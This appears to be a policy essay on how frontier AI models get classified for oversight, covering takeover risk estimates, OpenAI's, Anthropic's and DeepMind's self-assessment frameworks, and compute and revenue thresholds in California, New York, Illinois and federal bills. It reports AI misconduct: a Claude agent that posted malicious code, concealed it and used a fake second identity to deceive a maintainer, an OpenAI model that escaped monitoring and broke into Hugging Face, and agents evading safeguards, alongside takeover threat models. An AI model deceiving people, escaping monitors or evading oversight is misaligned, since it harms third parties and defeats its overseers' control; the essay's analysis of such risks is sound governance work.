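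Estimates of *p*, the probability of catastrophe, vary widely. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", while Andrew Ng put the risk of extinction over a century at one in 10 million. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, as putting the existential threat above 50%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

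These estimates all concern AI in general, but the rule requires a figure for one model. If 20 frontier models share a 10% yearly risk equally and independently, each has about a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster. If only five share it, each has about a 2.1% chance. Whether the average model crosses a 2% line therefore depends on how many models share the risk. In practice, the most capable models would account for most of the risk. The line for a takeover would also be much lower than 2%, because a takeover would cost vastly more than $1 billion.

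Small costs also add up. Suppose an oversight body brings 1,000 models under oversight, each with an estimated 3% chance of being dangerous. If the estimate is right, the body avoids an expected $30 billion in losses and wastes about $19 billion on harmless models, which is worth doing. If the true chance is 0.3%, it avoids $3 billion and wastes about $20 billion. Each decision looked reasonable, but all of them relied on the same wrong estimate. Reviewing so many harmless models also leaves reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

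The worst problem appears when the possible loss, *L*, is very large. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same $20 million of testing is worthwhile if the chance of it is at least two in 100,000. No practical test could show that the model behind a translation app falls below that threshold. If the possible loss is human extinction, the rule covers practically anything called AI, so it can't help a body choose which models to oversee.

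So the rule needs an addition. One option is to accept an estimate of *p* only when someone can describe how this particular model might cause the harm and point to a measured ability that makes the description credible. Another is to rank models by estimated risk and cover as many as the reviewers can examine properly. Either option would exclude the translation app but would probably still cover a model that speeds up its maker's research or comes close to a threshold for hacking.

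### From "too early" to "now"

Waiting to regulate exposes people to danger, but it also gives lawmakers time to learn what to write. The rule accounts only for the danger, whereas for several years Amodei thought the benefit was larger. He recounts that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed AI might one day help make biological weapons that could threaten millions, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed laws would probably have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the worst dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy, and thinks that when the list of requirements is fixed, those that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the effort.

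Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, including California's SB 53. Lawmakers could use this information to write more precise rules later. Amodei now writes that "the risks are clearly here". His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability led him to conclude that frontier models had become tools of national strategic importance. He wants regulation modelled on aviation, in which models above a compute threshold must undergo outside testing and the government can block a release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

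Only part of this argument is about precursors. Amodei waited for evidence of hacking risks and thinks he now has it. He says biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind, so he is asking for oversight of those two areas in advance. A critic could fairly reply that his old worry about badly aimed rules still applies to them. His answer is to limit the government's power to the four named risks and to hold back harsher measures, like those that might suit nuclear materials, until models warrant them.

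Christiano's warning is about future AI systems. In February 2023 he introduced his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) as "a little bit on the crazier end". In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would run things in pursuit of their own goals, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, with meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

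A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant. That fits Patel's account of their conversation, in which he put next year's risk at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year on the current path.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation earlier in 2026, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity, posing as a user, to argue for the request. This is good evidence that a present model will deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence about takeover, which would require beating everyone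 who tried to stop it, not just one maintainer.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, because a rival could steal the methods and race ahead just when the careful companies slowed down. He also doubts that developers' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice problems and respond properly. An oversight body that took this seriously would need authority over research as well as finished models. Constantin notes that Christiano admits few people share his view.

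### Warnings that outsiders cannot check

Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence, partly because changes this large and fast are very rare and claims about them should need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale, and don't show that the alarmed are wrong about the direction. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many unworried people now expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. If they are right, an oversight body could wait for a model to cross the threshold and still have years to act, which would make the lead-time argument much weaker. The argument would weaken less for hacking, because an attacker needs no new factories.

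A more awkward reply is that the most alarming evidence is inside the companies. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers, which may well be true, but readers can't judge the evidence for themselves. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, but the public could not test the models that worried them.

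The warnings also rely partly on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents Christiano's new forecasts as a prominent reaction to the METR report. Christiano also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and outsiders can examine those results. But to the extent that several experts revised their forecasts because of one redacted report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

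Alexander responds to the suspicion that AI companies' warnings are just a way to promote their products. Many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and experts without company ties are just as worried. This is persuasive evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show that a particular unreleased model is dangerous. Outsiders are right to give a claim they can't check less weight than a published test.

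That gives sceptics little support, because the companies' reassurances are just as hard to check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR needed its access as a reviewer to discover this.

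An oversight body that may examine only models already shown to be dangerous will rarely get access in time. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then check the warning without publishing the research secrets, although everyone else would have to trust its account of what it found.

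## The case for letting the developer decide

Before a model is released, usually only the company that built it can examine it fully. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind classify their own models under published scaling policies, which require stronger safeguards for more capable models. Defenders of this arrangement point out that nobody else knows a model as well or can act as quickly on a bad result. Opponents reply that the company judging whether a model is dangerous also wants to sell it.

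### From a test score to the chief executive

OpenAI's procedure begins with a choice about which dangers to look for. Under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, a danger gets High and Critical tiers only if it meets five conditions:

1. OpenAI can describe how AI could cause the harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the ability involved.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. People could not have done the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
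5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it studies without fixed tiers. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to do worse in tests than in real use.

Besides new models, the framework covers big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its parameters or letting customers train it further on their own data. It also covers minor updates and compressed versions that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) to assess.

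Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm might occur, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, so two identical models could get different recommendations a year apart.

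OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only an advisory role. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The chief executive, or a delegate, can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power than the advisory group, but it began with a conflict of interest. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, one of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would examine. In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon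 University.

The committee gained firmer powers in 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, describes the main ones. The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The corporation must consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. The foundation oversees those decisions through the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

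The committee can halt a release even if the model is below the thresholds that would normally prevent it, without first having to win an argument about classification. If the committee suspects the tests missed something, it can act on that suspicion, which neither a compute threshold nor a test score allows.

But the committee depends on management for most of what it knows. Although it can demand reports, a director who has never heard of a problem won't know which ones to ask for.

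### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, whom outside reviewers cannot overrule. OpenAI mostly rules on one launch at a time, while Anthropic's published Risk Reports cover its models together. The combined reports make the total risk easier to see, but make it harder to tell when a particular model crossed a threshold.

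Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the companies' policies, quotes the rule that applied at the time. After an alert, the response plan went for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Under that wording, an outsider could not tell in advance which council would decide.

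A council may be harder for one determined executive to pressure, but OpenAI and Anthropic name the people who decide, so it is clear who is responsible. Google reports test results in the model cards for its releases. Under the 2025 framework, it also aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with.

An early comparison in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. They have since done so to different degrees. OpenAI's board committee can stop a launch, while Anthropic's outside reviewers can only disagree publicly.

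### What only the company can see

The argument that developers should decide because they have access to the necessary information is strongest for AI that improves AI. OpenAI rates a model High in this area if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' output in 2024. A model can be rated Critical if, for example, it causes a generation of improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and the faster pace lasts several months. An outsider could test how well the model writes code, but could not apply either definition without OpenAI's internal records.

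The developer has other advantages in testing a model's hacking and biology capabilities. A proper test needs a version of the model that almost never refuses, and each additional group that holds such a version increases the risk of theft or misuse. The developer also knows what was in the training data, so it can tell whether a model might have memorised the answers to a test, as OpenAI worried when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

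The other argument for letting the developer decide is speed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is dated 7 August. It describes tests run "over the past few days" and reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. A legislature could not have acted that quickly. A regulator with staff inside the company might have, but it would have used the same test results.

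The company also gave up development time and computing power. Its two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes slow itself down without an outside order, but weaker evidence about ordinary months, because OpenAI had just had to explain how its agents broke into another company.

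A company can also change a test faster than lawmakers can change a statute. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Assessors learn little from that method about an agent that works for hours with its own tools. If a law had mandated that method, it would now require the wrong test, whereas OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year and can replace a test at any time.

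The same freedom lets a company drop a danger from its framework. OpenAI's original framework included persuasion, but the April 2025 revision removed it because such risks did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The subject returned in May 2026 because the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider "harmful manipulation". It is now one of four risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI calls its approach to the subject exploratory and thinks, perhaps rightly, that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

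### A judge with something to sell

A conflict of interest can distort a classification even if nobody lies. Under the rule for weighing the two errors, *C* / (*C* + *L*), a needless restriction costing $20 million (*C*) and a possible loss of $1 billion (*L*) put the line at about 2%. Suppose, though, that the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, because the rest would fall on strangers. It is then comparing $20 million with $100 million, and its line moves to

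20 / (20 + 100) ≈ 17%

A developer that honestly put the danger at 10% would leave the model out, although the public would want it in.

The usual reply is that publication and outside review make a bad ruling expensive. Let *s* be the share of the damage that the developer pays, *q* the chance that reviewers expose a mistaken ruling, and *F* what exposure would cost the company in lawsuits and lost customers. The developer's line becomes

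*C* / (*C* + *sL* + *qF*)

If exposure would cost the developer $1 billion and reviewers have an even chance of catching the mistake, the line falls to about 3%, close to where the public would put it. If reviewers have only a 5% chance, the line is still about 12%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the reply holds only if reviewers can see enough to catch a mistake and the developer loses a lot when they do.

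OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning. It writes that outside testers provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expected. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the present rules, under which the company publishes what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release each major model. It may redact or summarise these findings to protect safety or its intellectual property.

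The company still controls much of the process. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a launch warrants them and suitable testing is "available and feasible". It also agrees confidentiality and publication terms with them. In a letter to Altman on 9 September 2026, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' attempts to evade safeguards, and that changes at OpenAI had made Astra "even less auditable" than earlier models. The letter is an accusation and doesn't settle what happened, but if the reports are right, *q* fell just as the models became more dangerous.

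METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is better evidence that outside scrutiny can work, because METR was able to publish it. But METR had access only because Anthropic granted it, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

Reviewers also need a standard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk but gives no figure for "sufficiently", so a reviewer who thinks a 5% risk remains cannot show that OpenAI broke the rule. OpenAI also interprets its own wording, which became an issue in the dispute over its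 coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

California law might supply some of the missing pressure, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement. That framework's top tier for hacking has almost the same definition as the Critical level in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also promises in the Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the explicit instruction to halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards appears only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may well follow that instruction, but outsiders would find it harder to enforce.

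### The Deployment Safety Board

Self-classification can also fail if a launch never reaches the people meant to review it. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest outside investor, once shared a Deployment Safety Board. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said the board approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. The board did not decide whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for its review.

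*The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes how the arrangement worked in practice. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it. OpenAI's management did not tell the company's directors. One director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

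A later disagreement was about whether a model needed review at all. In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper, updated version of GPT-4. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said Turbo did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

These are a journalist's reconstructions of private conversations, and they don't show that either model was dangerous or that a review would have changed anything. One could also defend either answer on whether Turbo needed a review. It was a version of a model that had already been reviewed, but it could handle much longer documents and had more recent knowledge. If Hagey's account is correct, the problem was that someone who wanted to launch the product decided whether a review was necessary, without asking the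 reviewers.

The India test exposed a different weakness. Two companies shared the joint board, so either could bypass it without the other's directors knowing. Microsoft may have thought a limited trial didn't count as deployment, but real people in India were using an unreleased model.

OpenAI's current framework closes part of this gap by giving doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. But someone who is sure that a launch needs no review has no reason to send it to the group. An automatic list of every launch and outside trial, including those managers consider minor, would help reviewers. With such a list, the directors would not have needed the employee in the hallway, and the joint board could have decided for itself whether Turbo was new enough to examine.

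### Rewriting the rules in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August, it had concluded that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios pointed out that most of the framework dated from 2023, when a model at the Critical level was hypothetical.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a mistake that the framework had not prevented. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left other training and testing unwatched. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

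This is the strongest evidence against the argument from access. OpenAI had the model, the data and the staff, and still misjudged the model. An outside authority, with less information, might have made the same mistake. But a rule requiring monitoring for every agent above a certain general level of capability would not have depended on anyone's estimate of that particular model. OpenAI has now adopted such a rule, and monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

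While OpenAI was changing its rules, it was also reorganising the people who apply them. It had announced a Preparedness team in October 2023, about two months before it published the first version of the framework. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's statement that "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the newspaper did not withdraw its story.

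The two accounts are closer than they sound. In both, senior staff take responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and hacking, and OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is largely over whether that still amounts to a team. This matters because some dangers span more than one subject. According to the framework, a model good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Specialists who each assess one subject could miss a combination like that, unless Jain or the Safety Advisory Group puts their findings together.

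OpenAI rated Astra under the old rules, and the new ones have come out a part at a time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into safety cases, detailed arguments like those used to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe enough to operate. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

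The guidelines would change who can block a training run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. After the training team makes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

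Giving each reviewer a veto is a much stronger check than an advisory group that leadership can ignore. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it seven times out of eight. The real figure is probably lower, because colleagues who read the same document and work for the same company tend to miss the same things. The dissent report is meant to reduce that problem, and it will work better if its author's career does not depend on the people whose run it criticises.

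The guidelines also make classification matter less. Under the Preparedness Framework, the strictest duties during development begin when OpenAI classifies a model as Critical. Under the guidelines, every frontier reinforcement learning run would need a safety case, whatever the model's tier, so underestimating a model would no longer exempt it. Someone at OpenAI would still have to decide which runs count as frontier.

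Neither of OpenAI's August announcements mentions the Safety and Security Committee, so the public cannot tell whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The attorneys general secured the committee's power to halt releases with situations much like this one in mind. A short public account of what the committee did would be the easiest way to show that the power works.

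OpenAI no longer argues that developers alone should judge their models. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Such an institution would have its own evidence about a model, but not necessarily the power to stop a release, which at OpenAI still belongs to the executives and the board.

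## The case for a numerical line in law

If a statute sets a numerical line, the developer doesn't get to decide whether the law applies to it. If the line is 10²⁶ training operations and a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ to train a model, the company falls under the law whatever its chief executive thinks of the model. Supporters of such lines value computation as a measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, outsiders can check it, and nobody has to trust the judgement of a company with a product to launch. Few of them think it measures danger well.

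### What a number is good for

California wrote this reasoning into SB 53, its frontier AI law. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the department must consider how early developers can know whether the law applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone outside the company can verify the answer.

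A capability threshold does badly on all of these. OpenAI needed weeks of testing to settle whether Astra was Critical, and outsiders had to take much of the result on trust. An inspector can estimate training computation from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they manage 40% of that:

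50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶

An inspector who assumed 30% or 50% instead would get 1.3 × 10²⁶ or 2.2 × 10²⁶, both over California's line. The inspector needs the company's own logs only when the estimate is close to the line.

The number still leaves some room for argument. SB 53 applies only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A company could dispute whether a model that only designs proteins fits that description. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but it doesn't mention the computation used to generate training data with another model.

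A numerical line determines only which developers have duties under the law. Once SB 53 covers a large developer, that developer still defines its own thresholds for catastrophic capability and judges its own models against them. This leaves a conflict of interest, but a company can no longer use self-classification to stay outside the law altogether.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 veto

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold to American policy. Developers had to tell the government about the training and safety testing of any model above it, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about a fifth of 10²⁶, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the threshold in Illinois's new law mirrors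 the order's, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which added a cost test. To be covered, a model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the computation had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. Lower thresholds of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million applied to a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model. The cost test was meant to reassure start-ups, few of which could spend $100 million on one training run.

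However, the cost of a given number of operations changes over time. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour delivers about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. If the price of computation halves, the same run costs about $69 million and falls below the dollar threshold, so the law no longer covers it, although the model is just as capable. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

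Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of where people would use the model.

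Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute line as SB 1047. The main change was to the duties of developers above that line. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to be able to shut a model down completely, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. An expert report that Newsom had requested came out between the two bills. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency encouraged the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to try again.

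Newsom's first objection also applies to SB 53, but it is weaker there because a crude line is easier to defend when the developers it covers must publish some documents than when they face new legal liability. The objection supports adding another test for specialised models, as Biden's order did for biology, but it doesn't show that the largest models should be exempt from oversight.

### California, New York and Illinois

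SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates developers at two levels. The lower level covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started a run intended to use that many. A frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

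A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature said it wanted to keep track of the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law, which comes close to conceding Newsom's point.

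Figures in such laws come from negotiation as well as analysis. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law lowered the figure to 50.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different test. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. According to JD Supra, that version exempted accredited colleges doing academic research. It also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. California's law has no explicit provision for distilled models.

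Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced the spending test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A company that has spent $400 million on training but sold almost nothing would no longer count as a large developer, but developers get the same figures in both states.

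Illinois adopted those figures too. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Starting in 2028, large developers will have to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework". That seems right for the definitions, since a developer that knows its computation and revenue can tell how all three laws classify it.

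### The bills in Congress

The simplest federal proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It covers anyone who develops a system using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the company's size. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and model parameters on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action.

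In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more cautious approach in their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It kept the line at 10²⁶ but counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue in the previous year was more than $50 million, and as a large developer only if it was more than $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws have no revenue test at the lower level.

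That lower test left a gap because a laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a model far above the line, yet have no obligations to the government as long as it sold very little. This was plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product.

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte introduced its core as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925 and lists Trahan among five original cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the bill's three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below.

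The base tier includes every developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents.

A developer enters the large tier if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance, and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

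The very large tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These developers must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would see unredacted records and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. An auditor in the tier below checks only whether the company follows its own framework.

The totals cover three years, so a company that averages about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year is in the large tier. Spending counts whether the company records it as an expense or as an investment, so reclassifying it doesn't lower the total.

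Obernolte and Trahan partly closed the gap in their draft by dropping the revenue test from the base tier. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory could spend $5 billion on AI, earn nothing and stay in the base tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Changing "and" to "or" in the definition would fix this, but it would also bring in companies with modest AI spending and large revenue from other businesses. A test based on spending alone would fix the problem without bringing in those companies.

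The bill has moved slowly. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add language on containing models. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

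### Anthropic's lower line

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes a compute line of 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure and the same as the EU's. A developer would also have to meet one of two size tests: more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Because either size test is enough, a developer with no revenue can still be covered if it spends enough on research and development.

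The size tests also address much of David Sacks's complaint that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden small developers. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED thought a handful of promising start-ups might soon qualify, because building a competitive model now takes billions of dollars. This is a weak objection to the test, since a start-up that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a compliance department.

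A smaller company would have no obligations under Anthropic's proposal, even if its model were far above 10²⁵. California's law and the FRONTIER Act would at least require it to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. Anthropic's line is therefore stricter than theirs for big companies with mid-sized models, but more lenient for small companies with big models.

### One company under ten sets of rules

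Larkspur is a hypothetical company with no parent company. It has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $200 million in computing. It earned $20 million last year and $30 million over the past three years. It spent $1.2 billion on AI research and development last year and $2.5 billion over the same three years.

| Rules | Status | Where Larkspur stands |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked, January 2025 | Must report its training and safety tests |
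| SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Full duties |
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| RAISE Act, first version | Replaced, March 2026 | Large developer, full duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Not a large developer |
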